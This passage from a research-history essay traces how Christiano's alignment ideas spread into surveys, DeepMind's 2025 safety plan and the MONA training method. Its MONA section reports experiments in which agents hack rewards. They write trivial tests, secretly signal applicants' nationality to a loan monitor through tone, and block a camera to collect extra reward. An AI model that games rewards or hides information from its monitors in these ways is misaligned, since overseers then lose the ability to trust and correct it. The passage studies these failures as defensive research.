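which means that some proposal stands up to every response, y. Each further level of assistance adds another "some" or "every". Mathematicians can write nearly any formal statement they care about with a finite number of these, which suggests that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. The analogy assumes that the person judges correctly at the end.

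Leike and colleagues also discussed a method closer to Christiano's scheme, in which a model imitates how an expert reasons. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, the model would first answer smaller questions about how many people live there, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. With 6 million people, two pineapples per person per year and a twentieth of a year in storage, the estimate would be 600,000. Leike and colleagues expected this method to be easier to interpret and trust than recursive reward modeling, but perhaps not competitive with it. Hubinger later made a similar comparison between imitation and approval.

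Their account kept a danger that Cotra had left out. They called it an important open question whether one assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next system. If developers could limit this build-up of errors, and if reward modeling produced aligned agents, one could argue by induction that the whole series was aligned, which is close to the argument Christiano had made on his blog. They also warned that a new system might do anything with a part of the task that nobody had thought to check.

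For these ideas, Leike and his coauthors cited the OpenAI paper and Stuhlmüller's page on factored cognition. Elsewhere in the paper they cited Christiano's blog post "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment". They did not cite Cotra, although Leike recommended her post that same month as one of the clearest accounts of the agenda. They thanked Alex Zhu for detailed feedback but did not cite his FAQ. Counting citations would therefore miss at least one explainer that had helped Leike, and possibly two.

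### Surveys that kept Cotra's name

Neel Nanda spent several months trying to get into alignment research and found it hard to understand how the field fitted together. He then spent about 20 hours drafting *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, which he showed to about 20 people. He published part of it in 2021.

Nanda put IDA first among three agendas for building safe AI, ahead of debate and Stuart Russell's work on machines that are uncertain about what people want. He called it "a notoriously hard idea to explain well" and wrote more about it than about most other topics. Like Cotra, he contrasted narrow training with more ambitious kinds and used the example of a superhuman personal assistant. But his first system was below human level, which avoided the misleading assumption in her version. He described each cycle as two steps forward and one step back, because amplification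 adds more ability than distillation loses.

Nanda was less careful in discussing safety. He wrote that a person working with many copies of an aligned system "should" remain aligned, since amplification just adds copies, but Christiano had treated this as a condition that someone still had to establish. Nanda did warn that people also used "IDA" vaguely, for a large family of methods that break problems down.

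Nanda sent readers who wanted other overviews to Shah's review and Hubinger's survey. He linked to an issue of Shah's newsletter for Andrew Critch's argument about failures of coordination between AI developers. Someone who began with Nanda's introduction could therefore go from one retelling to another without opening many of the original posts. The reading list for newcomers adapted from the AGI Safety Fundamentals course included only one post from Christiano's sequence, and it was optional.

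Academic surveys usually place the scheme under scalable oversight. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey by Ji and colleagues, gives IDA its own subsection. It cites the OpenAI paper for the scheme, but its account is much closer to Cotra's. Like hers, it calls the person H and the first assistant A[0], and says that training gives A[0] nearly human-level ability. The OpenAI paper calls the model X and starts it with random answers. A[0]'s near-human ability is Cotra's most doubtful assumption, and it probably reached the survey from her account, published five years earlier.

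The same subsection discusses DeepMind's Gato as a system that hints at the potential of amplification but has no safe way to amplify or distil itself. A newcomer's forum post had already paired Gato with Cotra's summary in 2022. The pairing is unusual, so Ji and his colleagues may have read the post, though they could also have thought of the pairing themselves. They kept the main caveat, that nobody yet knew how to preserve alignment through both amplification and distillation.

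*Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), another survey, classifies IDA as a form of task decomposition and describes only the loop. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) also treats iterated amplification as decomposition, alongside feedback from AI systems and debate.

Short summaries sometimes understated the person's role. *Expert Survey* (2025), which lists priorities for research on AI reliability and security, describes IDA as using weaker AI systems "to teach and amplify smarter successors" and mentions people only as one possible source of feedback on the smaller tasks. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) contrasts iterated amplification with debate, which "keeps humans in the loop", and proposes a method meant to combine the advantages of both. But Christiano and colleagues had said that a person must take part, because the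 model learns what counts as a good answer from how the person combines the answers. The misunderstanding has some basis, since H′ takes over most of the person's work during training and a sophisticated X might eventually choose the sub-questions.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), a research paper on checking the work of more powerful systems, gives fuller credit. It cites the OpenAI paper and Cotra for iterated distillation and amplification, and a 2016 text by Christiano for the ideal of a person delegating to copies of themselves.

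| Text | Name for the scheme | Sources cited for it |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Alignment* | IDA | The OpenAI paper |
| *Large Language Model Alignment* | IDA | The OpenAI paper |
| *Neural Interactive Proofs* | Iterated distillation and amplification | The OpenAI paper and Cotra |
| *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* | Iterated amplification | The OpenAI paper |
| *Expert Survey* | IDA | The OpenAI paper |

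Three of these five texts use Cotra's name for the scheme but cite only the OpenAI paper, which calls it something else. Their authors must have got the name from her summary or from someone who had used it. Researchers had good reason to cite the OpenAI paper, since it contains the experiments and its first author invented the scheme. But the citations don't show how much of the explanation came from elsewhere.

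At least one explanation came from an AI system. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that supports its answers with web pages. In one conversation in the paper, a user asks about approaches to AI safety, and Sparrow recommends IDA, using an article by Alex Moltzau. The user then asks whether repeating the process would make it slower. Citing LessWrong's introduction to iterated amplification, Sparrow answers that it would not, because each new AI takes less time to build than the last. That reason is wrong. The process stays fast because of distillation, which Sparrow left out.

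### Amplified oversight at Google DeepMind

Shah influenced later work through his job as well as his newsletter. By 2025 he was listed first among 30 authors on Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. His co-authors included Nanda, as well as Tom Everitt and Shane Legg, who had both worked on the 2018 reward modeling paper.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses "amplified oversight" for methods in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. The aim is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. For example, a person might need a very long time to check a legal contract of several thousand pages, but if a second AI points to a possible flaw in a few lines, the person can quickly decide whether it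 is one.

Both parts of that aim resemble ideas of Christiano's. Understanding all the AI's reasons is close to universality, and unlimited reflection recalls the "enlightened judgment" that HCH was supposed to capture. The plan's definition cites neither idea. It builds on a principle called "informed oversight". Rice had listed that term as one of Christiano's, but Leike and colleagues had linked it to a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor and others, so the wording alone is not enough to tell where the principle came from.

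The plan gives iterated amplification two sentences of its own, plus a comparison with recursive reward modeling and debate. Debate, the main example throughout, gets several paragraphs. Shah and colleagues said that they prioritized research with empirical support, and researchers had tested debate on both people and language models, with mixed results. In many of the experiments, the judge could not read the whole text being debated. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, one study found that debate was not significantly better than simply asking the judge. Another found that training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. This was still more evidence than the plan gives for amplification, for which it cites only the 2018 paper.

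The plan credits Christiano, with various co-authors, for several other ideas:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback
- debate, in a paper led by Geoffrey Irving
- cross-examination, which lets a debater put a question to a copy of its opponent that has no memory of the debate
- eliciting latent knowledge
- learning the prior

The plan gives Barnes's name for learning the prior, "imitative generalization", first and cites both her explainer and Christiano's original post. Its passage on amplification does not formally cite Cotra's retelling. Barnes had worked on imitative generalization with Christiano, and there was no technical paper on it for later writers to cite instead.

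Shah and his colleagues also discussed the possibility that an AI may act on patterns in its data that nobody can put into words, the problem that had led Christiano to the idea. They said better oversight might not be enough in such cases. They also saw a risk in splitting problems up. A system working on one part may lack information about the purpose of the whole task, and the system combining the parts may lack information about how the others reached their answers. They compared this to the Challenger disaster, in which managers did not take engineers' concerns seriously enough.

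Amplified oversight also has a smaller role in the plan than amplification had in Christiano's scheme, where each aligned model helps to produce the next. It addresses flaws in what training rewards. A separate set of methods, called robust training, deals with models that learn the wrong goal from good feedback. Shah had noticed the same pairing in most of Hubinger's 11 proposals. Because both might fail, the plan is also to restrict the finished model's access and monitor it constantly, as with an employee who cannot be trusted. Amplified oversight can help here too, because monitors that use little compute can pass the most suspicious cases to slower and more capable ones.

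Shah's own influence shows most clearly in how the plan divides up the risks. The plan defines an AI as misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. An AI that overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance has made a mistake. The plan sets mistakes aside, on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering can handle most of them and that they are much less likely to cause severe harm.

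Shah had defended nearly the same division in 2018, in his comment on *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. Not everyone writing about AI safety had adopted Christiano's narrow sense of alignment. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden et al. (2023) define alignment by behaviour rather than intent, calling a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

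Shah, the plan's first author, had been arguing publicly for more than six years that mistakes should be separated from misalignment, first in reply to Christiano. His 29 co-authors may have had their own reasons for the distinction, and engineers in other fields also treat accidents differently from sabotage.

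## Which ideas lasted, and whether retelling explains it

Few of Christiano's ideas had an advocate as persistent as Shah was for intent alignment. The table below compares 12 of them, using these rules:

- **Sequence:** Christiano's reading sequence has a post about the idea.
- **Newsletter:** Shah explained it, by name or in other words, in the newsletter or in his 2018–19 review.
- **Survey:** at least one of Hubinger's 11 proposals builds on it.
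- **Explainer:** someone other than Christiano wrote a text mainly about it. "No" means that LessWrong's index of posts on iterated amplification has none.
- **Paper:** a technical paper develops it, or an experiment tests it.
- **2025–26:** "yes" means that researchers or developers used it in their own work, under any name. "Partly" means that they only discussed it, used the term or aimed at something similar.

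Blank cells are unknown, or don't apply. Nobody can run an experiment on intent alignment, for example, because it is a definition.

| Idea | Sequence | Newsletter | Survey | Explainer | Paper | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosaic AI alignment | Yes | Yes | | | | |
| Intent alignment | Yes | Yes | | Comment only | | Yes |
| Approval-directed agents | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HCH | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | Partly |
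| Factored cognition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst-case training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability amplification | Yes | | No | No | | |
| Security amplification | Yes | | No | No | | |
| Meta-execution | Yes | | No | No | | |
| Universality | No | Yes | | Yes | | Partly |
| Learning the prior | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |

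The "yes" for iterated amplification in the last column is generous, because it rests on Deep Cogito, which used the training loop without Christiano's safety conditions. Prosaic AI alignment is hard to score because anyone who tries to align systems built with current methods relies on the idea, usually without saying so.

### What separates the ideas that lasted

Ten of the 12 ideas were in the sequence, including the last three in its reading order, which nobody seems to have taken up. Christiano's selection therefore can't explain why some ideas lasted and others didn't. The newsletter probably can't either, because it followed the sequence and may well have covered those three too.

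Early popularity is no better a guide to which ideas lasted. On the Alignment Forum's *Iterated amplification* page, "Approval-directed agents" had 7 points in October 2025, fewer than the posts on reliability amplification (9), security amplification (8) and meta-execution (9). Yet of the four ideas, only approval-direction became a DeepMind training method.

The fairest comparison is between posts that started from nearly the same place. LessWrong's *Iterated amplification* index gives these figures for four of the five posts in the sequence's last part:

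| Post | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance* | 23 | 12 |
| *Reliability amplification* | 24 | 3 |
| *Security amplification* | 21 | 2 |
| *Meta-execution* | 20 | 1 |

Readers liked the four posts about equally. Hubinger then explained and developed the first post's idea and used it in five of his 11 proposals. No one did anything similar with the ideas in the other three.

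This is the table's best evidence for the value of retelling, but Hubinger extended the idea as well as explaining it. Also, the post already had more comments than the others, perhaps because adversarial training was a standard technique that machine-learning researchers knew how to discuss and test.

A separate explainer does not reliably keep an idea in use. Universality fell out of use despite a careful one, and intent alignment lasted with only Shah's comment. Iterated amplification had more explainers than any other idea here, most of them on LessWrong, but discussion there still declined. The site's index lists 21 posts on it from 2018, 14 from 2019, nine from 2020, three from 2023 and one from 2024. Part of the decline may come from people tagging fewer posts or filing the subject under scalable oversight.

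It is hard to tell whether a new name helped an idea last, because new names usually came with new explanation or development. "Imitative generalization" arrived with Barnes's explainer, and "relaxed adversarial training" with Hubinger's development of the method. Universality kept a name already used for something else, which can't have helped, but people still recognise HCH, which kept its odd acronym.

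Whether an idea was tested in an experiment is a somewhat better guide than retelling to whether it lasted. Worst-case training, iterated amplification and approval-direction all have technical papers and later users. But factored cognition, which Ought tested with real people, now survives mostly as part of other schemes, and intent alignment reached DeepMind's plan without an experiment.

The clearest difference between the ideas that lasted and those that didn't is whether someone inside a laboratory adopted the idea and kept working on it. Shah did this for intent alignment, and Hubinger did it for worst-case training while at OpenAI. This difference partly reflects how the table was made, since laboratories produce much of the work it counts as use in 2025 and 2026. Approval-direction is a useful check because one of its users later said where he had got the idea.

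### MONA, a training method based on approval

Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind described Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a way to train AI systems on an overseer's approval of single steps.

The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a false success later. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, but that stops working once a system can find plans that nobody understands.

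In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s learns to choose the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + expected future rewards

MONA removes the future rewards and puts the overseer's judgement in their place:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose steps look useful to the overseer. It has an incentive to make its present step look better than it is, but not to arrange things so that its later steps score well.

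In one experiment, an agent writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code to pass them. A language model rewards the tests for being correct but not for being thorough, and this reward has a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. If the agent's code would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and 100% of a trivial set, ordinary reinforcement learning gives a total reward of 0.7 for thorough tests (0.1 + 0.6) and 1.1 for trivial ones (0.1 + 1), so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 0.1 either way, so the agent gains nothing by making them easy.

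The real agents behaved much like this. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times for a sorting problem, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list, and it did better than the ordinary agent on tests that neither had written.

### The loan experiment

The loan experiment gives clearer numbers. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A second model read the summary and penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality.

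Farquhar and his colleagues had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1. The best average score without using nationality was therefore

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The ordinary agent got a near-perfect score, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one example, it praised the very low debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the researchers changed only the teacher's nationality to English, the agent warned of very little disposable income. Switching nationalities in this way greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score.

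The MONA agent, given the same rewards, scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference. The researchers repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

They also found that the monitor did not fully explain the hiding. In one run they accidentally reversed the penalty, so the ordinary agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The agent still left it out of the text, probably because the model already tended to avoid mentioning it, and signalled it through tone instead.

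Approval prevents reward hacking here only if the overseer judges a step before seeing its outcome. In another version, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the copy's result as the approval. The agent learned to sway the frozen copy with the tone of the summary, and the reward hacking returned.

### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and his colleagues accept the drawback that Christiano had illustrated with chess: the action that looks best to the overseer may not be the best one. They doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled experts during its 2016 match against Lee Sedol and later turned out to be brilliant.

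An agent trained with MONA can still outperform the people who supervise it. Suppose rᴬ is the value of letting an expert take over after the agent's action. The agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert did the rest. Doing this at every step gives a total reward at least as high as the expert's, while perfect imitation would only equal it. The guarantee covers measured reward, so it is only as good as that reward.

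MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming experiment, for example, an agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA also does not guarantee that an agent will avoid longer hacks, since each step of such a hack might happen to look good. Farquhar and his colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought were too weak to need it.

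They also released code for a small grid world in which an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and earn a second reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged this code and checked the released results. The ordinary agent cheated by blocking the camera 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

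Those results used a perfect overseer. Heath, an independent researcher, also trained models to provide the approval. In his best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that has barely learned the task may be unable to cheat at it. The run is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

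### How the idea reached DeepMind

Farquhar and his colleagues credit Christiano, writing that his approval-directed agents set out "a similar conceptual target" to their own, which they formalised and prepared for experiments. They cite his original 2014 blog post, not the copy in the sequence or anyone's explanation of it. In *MONA*, a forum post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also say they drew on Christiano's proposals.

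The discussion under that post is more informative than the references. A commenter asked how MONA related to an idea he had written up about two years earlier. Holden Karnofsky, who had been on ARC's board, had explained the idea to him, and he believed Karnofsky had got it from Christiano.

One of the paper's authors, apparently Shah, said it was the same idea. He was fairly sure he had got it "either via Paul or his blog posts", and also through Jonathan Uesato, a researcher who he thought had got it from Christiano. His co-authors had learned it from him or Uesato. He had forgotten the commenter's write-up when the paper came out and happened to come across it the next day.

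One of the paper's authors had known about a written retelling of the idea, but it appears to have played no part. The idea reached most of the team through colleagues. This is one person's recollection, and he could not separate what he had read from what he had heard. But he had no obvious reason to play down the retelling, and he readily acknowledged that the idea was not new.

Shah had also spent years summarising Christiano's work, which very likely helped him understand approval-direction and see what to do with it. A retelling can affect the field through its writer, even if no reader takes up the idea.

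People had kept working on related ideas, so "revival" is also not quite the right word. The idea looks dormant mainly to someone tracking it by name. Uesato had led a 2020 paper on a related use of approval, in which the feedback on an action does not depend on that action's effects, and Hubinger's survey included approval-based amplification the same year.

The name may already be fading again. Heath's discussion of earlier work on approval-based supervision covers reward modeling and feedback on individual steps, but not approval-directed agents. Some of Christiano's other terms remain familiar. In comments on the forum post, one reader suggested doing "something like IDA" to improve the judges and another suggested using HCH, both without explaining the terms.

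### What citation studies can't show

There seems to be no published study of how forum posts and papers in AI safety cite each other. Counting those citations might be a better way to trace ideas than relying on memory.

*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found a significant increase in research in the field since 2015. The audience was therefore growing throughout the years in which people explained Christiano's work, so an idea could have gained readers without being retold. Studies of the academic literature like this one don't address whether retelling made ideas last.

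*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research through a network analysis of 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Researchers connect mostly within their own group, with 83.1% homophily, a measure of that tendency. The few links between the groups depend on a small number of authors and papers, and removing these makes the separation much worse.

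A few people may connect the forums with the conferences in the same way. Shah and Hubinger are likely examples, since they wrote for both audiences. But a network made only of conference papers leaves out the newsletter and comments on the Alignment Forum.

Reviews of the field can have the same gap. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers peer-reviewed research and leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, though it acknowledges that a comprehensive analysis would include them.

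A study that included them would still undercount retellings, because researchers usually cite whoever had the idea first. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines an argument that a particular AI system is safe, cites a 2021 post on Christiano's blog directly. The MONA paper also cites the 2014 post directly. These references show that informal posts can enter the technical literature without a formal version, but they don't show how anyone found the posts.

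Acknowledgements and comment threads would be a useful supplement, but they depend on people remembering, and on someone asking.

### Retellers choose ideas that already interest people

Even if a complete citation study found that ideas with explainers lasted longer, the explainers might not be the reason, because people don't choose at random which ideas to explain.

A made-up example shows how misleading the comparison could be. Take 12 ideas, six promising and six weak. Writers explain five of the promising ideas and one of the weak ones. Each promising idea has a 5 in 6 chance of lasting and each weak idea a 1 in 6 chance, whether or not anybody explains it. The expected number of survivors is then

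- among the six ideas with explainers: 5 × 5/6 + 1 × 1/6 = 4.3
- among the six without: 1 × 5/6 + 5 × 1/6 = 1.7

Explained ideas last 2.6 times as often as unexplained ones, even though the explainers have no effect on which ideas last. The table has only 12 real ideas and many unknown cells, so its pattern could easily have arisen the same way.

There is good evidence that writers did choose like this. Shimi took up universality after hearing Shah praise it. Barnes and Hubinger worked with Christiano, so they knew which of his ideas he thought worth pursuing. Christiano offered his prize for criticism three days after habryka recommended Cotra's summary, so it is hard to tell which of the two led to the posts that followed.

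The most informative cases are those that go against this bias. Few people had discussed universality in public before Shimi explained it, and few did afterwards. Approval-direction drew little attention in the sequence, and the MONA paper doesn't cite the one text devoted to explaining it, yet DeepMind built a method around the idea. If ideas lasted mainly because people explained them, universality should have been taken up more than approval-direction.

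Neither case shows that explainers are useless. Universality might have disappeared completely without Shimi. Selection can't explain Hubinger's account of Zhu's FAQ, because he describes how reading it affected him. But one reader's account does not show how common such effects were.

### The other explanations

#### Formal publication

The 2018 paper gave later surveys a respectable source to cite for iterated amplification. Learning the prior had no technical paper but still appears in DeepMind's 2025 plan, so an idea can evidently stay known without formal publication.

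Publication may matter more for putting an idea to use. People discussed approval-direction as a blog post for more than ten years. After Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA at a major machine-learning conference and released the code, a stranger could build on it within about a year. But someone must already care enough about an idea to write the paper, so publication can't explain where that interest came from.

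#### Shared employers and co-authors

Working relationships with Christiano fit more of the cases than any other explanation. Hubinger, Barnes and Leike had all worked with him, and even people who seemed to be outsiders often had institutional links to him. Chi, for example, drafted her guide at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2019, and AXRP introduced Christiano as a research associate there in 2021.

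MONA is the strongest example because there is testimony about each step. But an explanation based on connections between colleagues is hard to disprove, because alignment was such a small field in 2018 that almost any two researchers would have had a colleague in common. Shah and Hubinger had also discussed universality with enthusiasm, but neither connection gave it a lasting role, since somebody still had to find a use for it.

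#### Independent discovery

Other people certainly found some of the mechanisms on their own. AlphaGo Zero used the amplification loop, and image researchers had already developed the technique behind latent adversarial training.

The same is true of MONA. Farquhar and his colleagues note that Knox and Stone had trained short-sighted agents on human feedback by 2012, two years before Christiano's post. A 2021 paper by Cheng and others used a formally similar combination of short-sighted training and outside guidance to help agents explore and learn.

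None of these researchers was trying to stop an AI from deceiving its overseer. They each found the mechanism independently, but the safety argument for using it can be traced to Christiano or people he knew. Independent discovery therefore explains the spread of training loops well, but it is a poor explanation for why Christiano's reasons for wanting them spread.

#### Technical merit

Some ideas may have lapsed because they were not good enough. Christiano himself decided that meta-execution could not work alone, and after that no explainer was likely to revive interest in it. It is harder to judge whether reliability and security amplification were good enough, because nobody seems to have tested them thoroughly.

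Approval-direction was as sound in 2014 as in 2025, so its merit can't explain why MONA appeared when it did. By 2025, language models had become able to act in several steps and learn to cheat, so researchers could measure whether approval prevented cheating. Even then, the team struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work with language models when it first tried more realistic settings.

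The author who traced the idea's history said that coming up with it was a small part of the work. Most of the authors had come to understand much better how it would behave in practice, and he thought they had learned an unusual amount from the experiments. An explainer can make an untested idea clear but can't supply experimental evidence. When a reader asked for tests on tasks the team had not picked for being easy to cheat at, the reply was that the core team had moved on to other things and hoped someone else would try.
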